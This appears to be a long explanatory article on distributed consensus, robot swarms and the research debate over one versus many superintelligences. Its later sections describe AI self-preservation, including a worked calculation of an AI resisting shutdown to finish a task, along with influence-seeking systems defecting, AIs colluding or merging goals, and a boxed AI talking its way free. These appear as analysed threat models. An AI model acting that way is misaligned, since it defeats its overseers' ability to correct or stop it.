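Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) found in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that agreement can be impossible to guarantee even among machines that never send false messages. In their model, each computer starts with a 0 or a 1, all computers that reach a decision must choose the same value, and both values must be possible outcomes. Every message eventually arrives intact, but it may take any length of time. The computers have no synchronised clocks and cannot detect that another has stopped. Under these conditions, no method without random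 choices can guarantee a decision if even one computer may stop without warning.

Suppose the computers in Madrid stop receiving replies from Wellington. They cannot determine whether somebody has cut the cable, the computers in Wellington have crashed, or the replies are just slow. If they wait, they may wait forever, but if they decide alone, their decision may conflict with one already made in Wellington. The theorem applies even when the cable is intact, because it requires only that one computer might crash.

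The proof shows how a decision can stay open forever. A situation is open if both 0 and 1 are still possible outcomes. Suppose no starting situation were open. Some would then lead to 0 and others to 1. Changing one computer's starting value at a time turns a situation of the first kind into one of the second, so two situations that differ in only one computer's value would have opposite outcomes. But if that computer stops at once, the others cannot tell the two situations apart and must reach the same decision in both, which is a contradiction. So at least one starting situation is open. Fischer and colleagues then show that from any open situation, some order of events delivers the oldest waiting message and leaves the situation open. Repeating this forever delivers every message without producing a decision.

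Timing that stays this unlucky is improbable in practice. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result does not rule out practical solutions. For example, a method that uses random choices can reach a decision with probability 1. They also proved that agreement is possible if the faulty computers are dead from the start and a majority is working, so the difficulty comes from computers that may die partway through.

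### How Paxos makes several computers behave like one

Leslie Lamport, who co-wrote the Byzantine generals paper, later designed Paxos, a method for reaching agreement among computers that may crash but do not send false messages. The computers never reach contradictory decisions, but they may fail to reach any decision. *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) describes the algorithm in two phases.

1. A computer that wants to make a proposal picks a new number and asks a majority of the computers to promise to ignore proposals with lower numbers. Each one that promises also reports the highest-numbered proposal it has already accepted, if any.
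2. If a majority promises, the proposer asks them to accept a value. If they reported earlier proposals, it must reuse the value of the highest-numbered one. Otherwise it can propose any value. The decision is final once a majority has accepted the same proposal.

Paxos works because any two majorities overlap. Suppose the three Madrid computers accept proposal 1, to close a gate, and one of them then crashes. A Wellington computer that makes proposal 2 needs promises from three computers, at least one of which must be in Madrid. That Madrid computer reports that it accepted the proposal to close the gate, so the Wellington computer has to propose the same thing.

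If somebody cuts the cable, Madrid can keep making decisions because it still has three of the five computers, while Wellington can make none until the connection is restored. Two proposers can also block each other indefinitely by issuing proposals with ever higher numbers, so the computers normally choose a leader and replace it if it does not respond within a set time.

The computers can use Paxos to choose their first command, then their second, and so on. Identical programs that start in the same state and carry out the same list of commands reach the same results, so a user can treat them as one reliable machine. This is the closest ordinary engineering comes to the shared memory and single will of fictional machine minds, but it depends on a leader, a majority of the computers and many messages. Google's Chubby, a service that helps other Google programs coordinate, works this way,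 usually within a single data centre.

### A shared memory or a prompt answer

In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed that a network service must give up either consistency or availability during a partition, when the network is cut into parts that cannot communicate. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved a version of this in 2002, and it became known as the CAP theorem, for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. According to *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015), researchers already knew of the trade-off in the 1970s.

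*Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2012) explains that if communication can fail, no service can guarantee both consistency and availability. Consistency means that the service behaves as if one computer handled every request, one at a time. Availability means that every request eventually gets a response. To see why, suppose somebody cuts the cable between Madrid and Wellington, and then somebody in Madrid changes robot 12's destination from the harbour to the airport. Somebody in Wellington asks where robot 12 should go. The Wellington computers have received the same messages as if the destination had not changed. They can give an answer that may be wrong, which gives up the guarantee of consistency, or refuse to answer, which gives up availability.

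This limits the claim that whatever one machine learns, all of them know. Wherever an enemy cut a robot army's links, the army would have to either stop to keep its shared memory perfectly consistent or keep fighting and accept that its parts might be following different orders. A very late message can force the same choice, since it has the same effect as a lost one.

Real services choose differently for different kinds of data. Gilbert and Lynch give the example of web pages, which companies copy to servers around the world. A slightly outdated page does little harm, and readers want it quickly. An airline can sell seats from somewhat old information while a plane is nearly empty, but it needs more exact information as the plane fills up.

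### A tenth of a second across the Earth

Even perfect cables are slow on the scale of a planet. Brodsky (2025), in *It's Time To Learn About Latency*, gives the speed of light in optical fibre as about 203,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Opposite points on the Earth's surface are about 20,000 kilometres apart, so a signal through a straight fibre needs

20,000 km ÷ 203,000 km/s ≈ 0.099 seconds,

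or about 100 milliseconds one way and 200 for a question and its answer. Real cables take longer routes along railways and around fishing grounds and earthquake zones. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) cites measurements in which the median internet delay was 3.1 times the minimum for light in a vacuum. At that ratio, a signal to the other side of the Earth would take about 200 milliseconds one way.

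Computers take longer to make a decision together than to send a message. Even if every message arrives on time, they need f + 1 rounds of messages to tolerate f crashes. To tolerate three crashes, a group spread around the planet would need four rounds, which take at least 0.4 seconds. That is fast enough to direct a war or manage an economy. But a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels four metres while it waits 0.2 seconds for an answer from the other side of the world, so it has to avoid branches by itself.

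Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, compares the time a signal takes to cross a mind with the time the mind needs for one basic step. The two are about equal in a human brain. He estimates that a mind that thinks at human speed could be up to 30,000 kilometres across before delays slowed it down. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg calculates that an Earth-sized system whose parts all stay synchronized could manage only about 25 steps per second, even with signals travelling at the speed of light. A system running at a billion steps per second could be only centimetres across.

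So the faster a machine thinks, the smaller it has to be to think as one. But Sandberg suggests that a much larger mind could work in layers, as the human brain does. Fast low-level systems in the brain do most of the work alone, and slower systems step in when necessary, yet people experience their minds as unified. This is a good reply to the argument from delay, though the local parts of such a mind would make most of the quick decisions themselves.

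### Planning for robots that see different things

A central planner also faces a very large number of choices. If each of ten robots has five possible actions, together they have 5^10 = 9,765,625 joint actions. A computer that checks a million combinations per second needs about ten seconds to check them all. Planning two steps ahead raises the number to about 95 trillion, which takes the same computer three years. Planners can often avoid this by treating distant robots separately, but that fails when each robot's best action depends on what the others do.

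The problem becomes much harder when the robots see different things and cannot tell one another about them. In 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman presented an exact result about this case in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. A planner has a complete description of the situation, including the chances of every outcome, and must write each robot a separate plan that specifies what to do after every possible series of observations. The robots share a reward and act for a limited number of steps. The question is whether any set of plans earns at least a given reward on average.

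For two or more robots, this question is NEXP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, which grows roughly like 2, 4, 8, 16 as the problem gets bigger. No method can solve every case in time that grows only like a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

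Suppose, for example, that a robot has five possible actions and makes one of two observations after each. A three-step plan has to cover 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations, so there are 5^7 = 78,125 possible plans for one robot and about 6.1 billion pairs of plans for two. A ten-step plan has to cover 1,023 situations, so one robot has about 10^715 possible plans.

The proof uses a puzzle in which only certain tiles may lie next to each other on a huge square grid. Each of two robots is given the position of one random square and must name a tile for it without knowing the other robot's square. They avoid a penalty only if their two tiles could belong to the same correct tiling. To be sure of avoiding it for every pair of squares, their plans must contain the same correct tiling of the whole grid. Just 80 random bits are enough to pick two squares from a grid of about 1.1 trillion squares. Deciding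 whether a correct tiling of such a grid exists is already known to be NEXP-complete.

The planner in this result is centralised, so Skynet would face the same difficulty in writing perfect instructions for two robots before sending them out of contact. If the robots could share all their observations instantly and freely, the problem would become one of planning for a single robot with incomplete information, which is still difficult but probably much easier.

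The theorem concerns the best possible plan in the worst case. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) describes an easier case, in which the robots do not affect one another's movements or observations and together see the whole situation. That problem is only NP-complete, as hard as many scheduling problems that businesses routinely handle with good approximations.

### Coordination without a centre

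While theorists were proving these limits, other researchers looked for ways to coordinate machines without complete information or a perfect plan. In the Contract Net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, a computer with a task to assign, called the manager, announces what the task involves, who may bid and by when. Available computers send bids, and the manager gives the task to the best bidder, called the contractor, which can then divide it and announce the parts. Any computer can be a manager for one task and a contractor for another, and if a contractor stops responding, the manager can announce the task again. Smith's main example was a network of sensors that tracked vehicles.

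In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky went further and described the human mind itself as a group of many small processes, which he called agents. "Each mental agent by itself can only do some simple thing," he writes, in a passage that Ananthaswamy (2026) quotes in *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*. When a child plays with blocks, one agent works to build a tower and another works to knock it down. If Minsky is right, a system can be one mind even if it has many parts that sometimes conflict. But he adds that only certain very special ways of joining the agents lead to intelligence, so connecting a lot of machines would not be enough.

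A year later, Craig Reynolds showed how little is needed for a group to look like a single being. He wanted to animate flocks of birds without scripting each bird's path. In Reynolds (1987), *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, each simulated bird, or "boid", reacts only to what is nearby. SIGGRAPH's *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* lists three rules in order of priority:

1. Avoid collisions with neighbours and obstacles.
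2. Match the speed and direction of neighbours.
3. Stay close to neighbours.

The boids have no leader or shared memory, and no boid has information about the shape of the flock. An obstacle can split the flock in two, and both halves fly on, which Wellington's computers cannot do under Paxos. The boids can do this because they don't need to agree on anything beyond staying together.

In *Programmable self-assembly in a thousand-robot swarm*, Rubenstein, Cornejo and Nagpal (2014) at Harvard University tested coordination without a central controller on 1,024 real robots called Kilobots. Each Kilobot is about as big as a stack of five US quarters and moves by vibrating on three stiff legs. It exchanges infrared signals with robots up to ten centimetres away and estimates their distance from the signals' strength. Every robot had the same program and the same picture of the shape they were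 to form, such as a star or the letter K.

The researchers placed four "seed" robots next to the crowd to mark where the shape should start. Each of the other robots worked out its position from neighbours that already had a position, so a coordinate system spread outwards from the seeds. Robots at the edge of the crowd then started to move around it. Each one followed the edge into the planned shape and stopped when it was about to leave the shape or reached a stopped robot in the same layer.

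The robots took about 12 hours to form a shape, an average of one robot every 42 seconds if all but the seeds found a place. They joined the shape in an orderly queue, though the roboticist Hod Lipson, quoted in The Scientist's *Collective Robot Behavior*, praised them for performing in "sort of perfect synchrony". People had given them one goal and one program. Popular Science's *1,024 Robots Self-Assemble Into Any Shape You Want* describes how the researchers could start all of them with a single command. After that, nobody steered the robots individually, and their method still worked when neighbours moved badly or measured distances wrongly.

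### Drone swarms and robot fleets in 2025 and 2026

The largest drone formations involve much less cooperation than the Kilobots. In June 2025, a light show in the Chinese city of Chongqing flew 11,787 drones at once. In such shows, a computer plans every path in advance, and each drone follows its own path using satellite positioning. This strong central command works only if every drone has the same plan. At a show in Orlando, Florida, in December 2024, several drones collided and fell, and one seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. The US National Transportation Safety Board said in its preliminary report that the final launch file had not reached the drones involved.

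Drones in combat have worse connections. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer in more than a hundred operations. A typical "swarm" had only three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. People chose the target and authorised the attack, and the software worked out the routes, which drone would strike first and what to do if a battery ran low.

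Because jamming is so common in Ukraine, both sides also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre for kilometres. The fibre protects the connection but ties each drone to its own pilot, which is almost the opposite of a swarm. Another response is to make the drones more independent. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a system in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones that could reportedly divide tasks among themselves while being jammed. The same month, the US Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, opened a contest with up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for groups of drones. People still set the goal in all these systems, but the drones have to make more of the remaining decisions on their own as connections fail more often.

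Robots that share one learned model are closer to Skynet's army in another way, because identical software controls all of them. In February 2025, the robot company Figure demonstrated two humanoid robots putting away groceries together. Both ran the same weights of a model called Helix on onboard computers. They had the same skills but separate cameras, and one had to physically hand objects to the other. In June 2025, Google DeepMind released a version of its Gemini Robotics model that runs entirely on the robot, partly for places with poor or no connectivity. Such a robot can keep working when its link fails, but it can't share what it sees with other robots during that time.

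Amazon's warehouses are more centralised. In July 2025 the company said it had deployed its millionth robot and introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the robots' routes. Amazon expected it to cut their travel time by 10 percent. Such a system can prevent congestion that no individual robot could predict, but a mistake in it could affect the whole warehouse.

During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets and added to the traffic jams. The taxis all use the same driving software, which treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, according to the company, though some also sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Each request was reasonable, but so many arrived at once that the staff fell behind. The cars got stuck together because they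 used the same cautious software and relied on the same small group of people, not because they had a common plan to block the streets.

Identical software can also let an attacker take over many robots. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre described a flaw in several robots from the Chinese company Unitree. The robots used the same built-in encryption keys for their Bluetooth connections, so an attacker who took over one could use it to take over others nearby, a weakness the Borg's shared link also had.

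### Loose coordination can be enough

The theorems describe what it takes to guarantee agreement or find the best possible plan, but a large group of machines can do great damage without either, because numbers can make up for poor coordination. Suppose that a hundred drones each choose one of twenty targets at random, without communicating. They waste many attacks by choosing the same targets, but about nine times out of ten, every target has at least one drone heading for it.

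Simple messages can achieve much more. Ananthaswamy points to African termites, which are a few millimetres long and build nests six or seven metres high, and suggests thinking about AI agents in the same way. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents of July 2026 used a message board. Ananthaswamy also describes research which found that a group of bees or other simple agents interacting by simple rules can be mathematically equivalent to a single larger agent that learns from many situations in parallel. Treating a group as one agent may sometimes give better predictions of what it will do, though the equivalence doesn't mean that the hive has experiences or plans of its own.

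The methods that make groups of computers reliable would also make a dangerous group hard to stop. A thousand computers that coordinate through Paxos can keep making decisions after 499 of them have crashed. If they used a method that tolerates false messages, an opponent could control up to 333 of them and still be unable to make the others disagree. Cutting the network would help only if no part of it still contained a majority of the computers. In the robot fleet example, cutting the cable would stop Wellington from issuing new orders, but Madrid would carry on.

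## One superintelligence or many: the argument among researchers since 1993

Researchers who take superintelligence seriously have mostly rejected the film version, in which a machine suddenly awakens and hates people. But they have argued for more than thirty years about whether advanced AI would end up as one agent that controls everything else. If so, the first such system has to be safe, because nothing else would be strong enough to correct it. With many systems, people may be able to use some to check others, but they also have to worry about what the machines do together when nobody is directing them.

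Networks were part of this argument from the start. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, listed four routes to intelligence beyond the human level in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Engineers might build computers that are "awake". Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". People might become so closely connected to computers that the combination counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

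Vinge's waking network resembles Clarke's telephone exchanges, except that it includes people. He saw a hint of it in Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, where people thinking together as a "group mind" helped administrators keep complicated computers running. Vinge doesn't explain what would give a busy network goals of its own. He writes only that, with enough connected devices, it "may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened", which leaves open whether anything would really have woken.

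Vinge distinguishes between weakly and strongly superhuman minds. A human-like mind that runs very fast is only weakly superhuman, and he asks whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. It would probably be a society of mind in Minsky's sense, with some very competent members, and its parts could copy themselves, merge, and grow or shrink to suit a problem. Vinge suggests that the bandwidth of a connection, the amount of information it carries per second, might one day mark the boundary between oneself and others. In that case, two machines with a slow link would be two minds, and they would gradually become one as the link got faster.

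### One agency in charge, or one mind

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated the question of who is in charge from the question of how many minds there are. His paper *What is a Singleton?* (2005, published in a journal in 2006) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control major features of its territory, such as taxation.

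A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that nobody could defeat would all be singletons. A singleton may contain many different independent agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does. Those living under a machine singleton might hardly notice it, because it could perform only a few background tasks, such as preventing war. Bostrom even counts a world in which all advanced individuals have come to share the same values, because the individuals and their values together act as one agency in his broad sense of the word.

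So a singleton and a single machine mind can each exist without the other. The program that steers every cart in a warehouse fits the popular picture of a single machine mind fairly well, but it controls nothing outside the building. Colossus becomes a singleton at the end of the film, while Skynet never quite does, because it loses its war.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long trend from bands of hunters to states and international organisations. He did not think this had to be bad, since a singleton could end arms races that separate powers cannot stop. But a bad one would be worse than a bad state, because no neighbours could overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees.

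In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much cleverer, roughly as people are cleverer than other animals. The collective form need not be one mind. Companies and the scientific community are weak versions of it, and their members keep secrets, quarrel and resign. Bostrom thought such a collective might become a unified mind if its members were connected closely enough, an idea close to Vinge's about bandwidth. He also argued that a superintelligence of any form could eventually build the other two.

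### How one agent could get ahead of all the others

The main argument for a single dominant agent goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes. In the 1960s, Good wrote that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpasses people at all such activities could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

Whether an intelligence explosion would leave one winner depends on its speed and the size of the leader's head start. Suppose one project is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If the ability of AI systems doubles every year, the leader is always about 19 percent ahead, which is enough for a business advantage but not for conquest. If ability doubles every week, three months is 13 doublings, and the leader is 2^13 = 8,192 times as capable as its rival. In his 2014 book, Bostrom argued that leading technology projects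 are usually between a few months and a few years ahead. A transition lasting days or weeks would therefore probably produce one winner, while one lasting decades would probably produce many.

Several AIs could also become one by agreement. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, described the incentive in a comment on *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Human organisations become harder to coordinate as they grow. AIs might avoid that problem by combining their goals and becoming copies of one another. Some countries might forbid such mergers, Dai wrote, but others would allow them to compete, and could end up with a single AI controlling a whole economy.

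To see why rivals might agree, suppose that two AIs are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of the world's resources. Each can expect to get half of the remaining 80 percent on average, or 40 percent. If they instead build a joint successor that spends half of everything on each one's goal, both get 50 percent. The successor would maximise a weighted sum,

V = w × U(A) + (1 − w) × U(B),

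where U(A) and U(B) measure how well the outcome satisfies each original AI, and w reflects its bargaining power.

This requires each AI to verify that the successor has the agreed goal and that the other AI has not kept a secret copy of itself. It also requires goals that can be written down and added together. Dai conceded that AIs without such explicit goals might find it harder to coordinate. Today's models lack explicit goals in this sense, since nobody can read a model's goals directly from its weights.

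The economist Robin Hanson has argued that separate AIs would have good reasons to stay separate and keep the peace through laws and property rights, much as people do. AIs that need contracts to deal with one another would then hesitate to break the laws that protect people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and Hanson's main opponent in this argument, wrote in 2022 that twenty superintelligences with different goals would most likely cooperate with one another and leave humanity out, because people could not inspect their code or check their promises. If he is right, people would be no safer with twenty superintelligences than with one.

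### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the speed of the intelligence explosion on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, in late 2008. Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, note that Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. "Foom" is their word for an AI's sudden leap in ability. The blog posts and the debate transcript make up most of a book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, which is more than 700 pages long.

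Yudkowsky thought that one project might find an AI design that could improve itself, and that this AI might go from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week. Hanson estimated that this would take about sixty doublings of its ability. That is one doubling every 2.8 hours and a total increase of about a billion billion times, whereas the world economy takes about fifteen years to double. Hanson saw no good reason to expect such a leap in one place, when nearly all the progress economists have studied comes from many small improvements by many people, who buy, copy and steal one another's ideas.

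Hanson also relied on history. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the age of hunting, every 1,000 years after the invention of farming and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. Hanson expected this rapid growth to happen across the whole economy, with many participants, much as industrial methods had spread from Britain to its rivals.

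Yudkowsky replied that all of those figures come from a period in which human brains stayed much the same, whereas an AI that improves its own design changes what does the inventing. He compared it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.9994 new ones, but at 1.0006 it grows, doubling about every 1,155 generations of neutrons until somebody stops it. On his argument, a tiny change in an AI's design could likewise start runaway growth, with no warning from the years of slow progress before it.

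His other example was the human brain. It has the same basic plan as a chimpanzee's and is about three times as large, but humans have achieved far more than three times as much. Hanson answered that people got ahead mainly through culture, which let them share and accumulate what they learned, rather than because each brain was so much better at thinking on its own.

A comment in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* uses that answer against Hanson. If culture made the difference, the first team to build machines capable of culture would be making "humans where we previously had only chimps", and could run them cheaply and very fast. The comment cites a ratio Yudkowsky used in the live debate, 2,500 years of human thought in eight hours on a computer, a speed-up of about 2.7 million times. A fast society of machines inside one company could then outgrow everyone else, so one project could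 win, as Yudkowsky argued, even if Hanson was right that progress is collective. This seems to be the strongest objection to Hanson, though it assumes the team has enough computers and can keep its methods secret for long enough.

In later writing, Hanson expected the next transition to last about a decade, which he thought would give ordinary software testing plenty of time to reveal machines whose goals differ from their owners'. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* asks what justifies inferring such a forecast from a trend in growth rates. Only two or three such transitions have occurred, which is very little to extrapolate from, but Yudkowsky had no past cases of a machine redesigning itself in a week.

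### Drexler's services without a ruler

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University, questioned whether very advanced AI has to be an agent, which Hanson's opponents assumed but rarely defended. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected that studies of superintelligence usually treat AI as a mind with a goal, an idea that scholars first developed as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He thought the AI systems of his day were quite unlike minds.

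Drexler's alternative is Comprehensive AI Services. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, Drexler (2019) argues that AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks such as designing a model, testing it and finding the errors. In his account, developers automate these tasks one by one. Technology then improves technology faster and faster, until there are AI services for practically every task, including developing new services.

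If a city wanted a bridge, for instance, one service could draft designs, another could look for weaknesses and another could estimate the costs. Each would finish its job and stop, and people would choose among the results. General ability would belong to the system as a whole. A kind of intelligence explosion would still occur, but no machine would improve itself, so none would be an obvious candidate to rule the world.

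Vinge had answered an earlier version of this argument in 1993. In a 1986 book, Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over the years, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" for the masters that incidentally led to freedom. Vinge also thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competitors would build machines with fewer rules.

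Critics of the 2019 proposal made a similar economic point, that many customers would rather tell a machine to make money and leave the details to it than ask for a bridge design and a cost estimate. Drexler allowed for agents as one product among many but claimed that progress doesn't require them. That claim is weaker than it may sound, because a dangerous agent could exist even if nobody needed it, and it could use all the other services.

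### Why a machine might resist shutdown without hating anyone

Such an agent could be dangerous without malice. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that, without special precautions, a sufficiently advanced one would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety, all to play better chess. Bostrom generalised the argument in 2012. Whatever its final goal, a system will usually achieve more if it continues to exist, keeps the same goal, becomes more capable and has more resources. These are instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing for the sake of something else.

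A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose that an AI has to deliver a set of maps by Friday. It has a 95 percent chance of success if it keeps running, and the maps have a 10 percent chance of getting finished without it. Its operators decide to switch it off on Wednesday. If the AI can try to prevent this and has an even chance of succeeding, the chance that the maps arrive rises from 10 percent to

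0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 10% = 52.5%.

An AI that judges its options only by whether the maps arrive will therefore try to stay on. It doesn't have to dislike its operators or have any feelings about its own existence.

If the argument is right, an AI could be dangerous without being hostile to humanity or suddenly becoming self-aware, so two of the six claims in the picture are unnecessary. The AI would still have to detect a coming shutdown and be able to act against it. A real chess program can do neither and is harmless. The conclusion also would not follow if the AI's goal gave enough weight to obeying its operators, or if the AI followed learned habits instead of comparing outcomes. The argument shows what a single-minded, well-informed agent would have reason to do, but not how often training produces such an agent.

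Christiano's 2019 essay gave reasons on both sides of whether training would produce systems that seek influence. Very many goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intend is a narrow target. A system that seeks influence would also do well in training, because doing well is a good way to gain it. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is capable of that strategy. Christiano thought it very plausible that developers would get influence-seeking systems unless they made an effort to avoid them.

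The instrumental argument also implies that a unified robot army would be harder to build. The argument applies to each agent separately, so an orchestrator's subordinates would have reasons to resist if it tried to switch them off, unless they shared its goal completely.

### Losing control with nobody in charge

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano says that failure will probably not match the "stereotyped image" of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. He instead describes two dangers that could overlap.

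One way people could lose control of AI is by using it to pursue what is easy to measure. Companies and governments use AI to raise profits or lower the number of reported crimes, because they can't easily measure whether people's lives are better. At first this works. Later, the easiest way to lower reported crime is to suppress complaints and create a false sense of security. People notice that something is wrong and improve the measurements, until the system becomes too complicated for them to understand. There may be no day when everyone agrees that control has been lost.

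The other danger comes from the influence-seeking systems, which behave well as long as doing so benefits them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few of them to stop cooperating, which worsens the disruption and leads others to do the same. Christiano calls this a "correlated automation failure". Military leaders might give an order and find that nobody carries it out. The systems don't need a common plan, since each one only has to recognise that the old rules no longer constrain it.

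Many readers took the essay to mean that there would be no robot armies. Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected in the comments that this was misleading, because by then any army worth having would consist of robots, and AI systems would control them. Christiano agreed. He wrote that the second part of his story "really is more like Terminator", and that takeover by robots might follow the quiet loss of control within about a year. He emphasized the earlier period because people could still do something about it then. He also expected, on balance, that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Shulman could imagine AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan's machines remained under human control.

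On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people could not just take back the work they had delegated to AI. If they had handed the world's work to 100 billion AI employees, those employees would form a collective system far more powerful than humanity, and nearly everyone working in it would oppose going back. The system could stop people from switching it off even if it were not a single mind, just as a large population can refuse to obey a small government.

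In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch attributes failure to the process that connects AI agents rather than to the agents themselves. He compares this process to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one member, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives, so stopping any one member achieves little.

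In Critch's main story, companies buy software that can do a manager's job. Those that automate more make faster deals, so the others have to follow. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and produce cheap goods, and their directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need. Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, or with banks automating instead of being left behind, and it ends the same way. He also describes a "flash war", in which two countries set their warning systems to retaliate automatically and one system malfunctions. In the historical false alarms of 1979 and 1980, people had time to check the warnings.

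Christiano doubted this, asking why an AI that really does what its owners want would let the oxygen run out, and why an automated chief executive wouldn't warn the board. Critch replied that the board would have told it to stop checking in so often because rival companies were moving faster. He argued that every board would prefer a slower pace, but they would fail to agree on one. Critch also treated an AI's agreement with human wishes as a matter of degree. A system that is right 99.99 percent of the time is very good, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

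The multiplication makes sense only if errors accumulate uncorrected, which Christiano doubted. He also thought companies could look after people while losing very little competitiveness. Critch's story is also in some tension with the prediction that AIs will merge, because machines clever enough to avoid a war by treaty should be able to negotiate a slower pace if somebody asks them to.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply this way of thinking to networks of agents. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system able to perform any task that people routinely perform, and argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. In their example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures and a third writes code to analyse the trends, and together they produce a financial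 report that none could produce alone. The researchers expect such networks to grow because a cheap specialist is good enough for most jobs, and because common messaging standards let agents from different companies work together.

Tomašev and colleagues write that a patchwork AGI "may lack a clear moment of arrival", whereas Skynet awakens at a definite moment. A patchwork AGI could also arrive suddenly if somebody introduced a much better orchestrator, or it could develop without any central orchestrator. Some of its members might be people doing narrow tasks. They propose detecting it by tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and by looking for stable clusters with unusually fast connections.

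They also suggest that a network could be easier to govern than a single mind, since its parts interact in the open. Their proposals include separate marketplaces for agents, automatic trading halts and identities that link every agent to a legal owner. These controls work only if the agents stay inside the marketplace, and the group admits that an agent is economically valuable because it can affect the outside world. The group's case for needing a patchwork of agents has also become weaker. In late 2025 they could write that most models failed at software tasks that take a person three hours, but single agents have improved a great deal since then.

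### Which side the AI industry of 2026 favours

So far, the evidence favours those who expected many agents. Several rival companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have comparable AI systems, and no project has used a technical lead to gain control over the others. No computer network is known to have developed a mind, and no AIs are known to have merged their goals.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI companies' leads over their rivals to stay short. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises. One of LeCun's premises is that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, which prevents anyone from gaining a lasting and decisive lead. The paper compares him with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence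 permanently. The two agree about the present state of the technology but disagree about how fast it will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. The short leads seen so far can't settle their dispute, because the case for a single winner assumes much faster progress than today's.

None of the early forecasts has proved very accurate. Drexler was right that companies would sell AI as a service and use it to automate AI research, but many of the services are now agents, and a few general models do work that he expected a wide range of specialised systems to do. That generality also counts against Hanson's view that AI would need a great deal of separately collected knowledge. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that AI had become more general, faster and earlier than he had argued it would in his debate with Hanson. But this came from enormous, expensive training runs that several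 companies could carry out, rather than from one clever design in one place.

The number of agents also overstates the number of independent participants. If five companies each ran a million instances of its own model, there would be five million agents but only five sets of weights. A flaw in one set could affect a million agents at once. In Bostrom's terms, copies that all held the same values might count as a single agency even if they never exchanged a message.

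## Why the picture keeps returning

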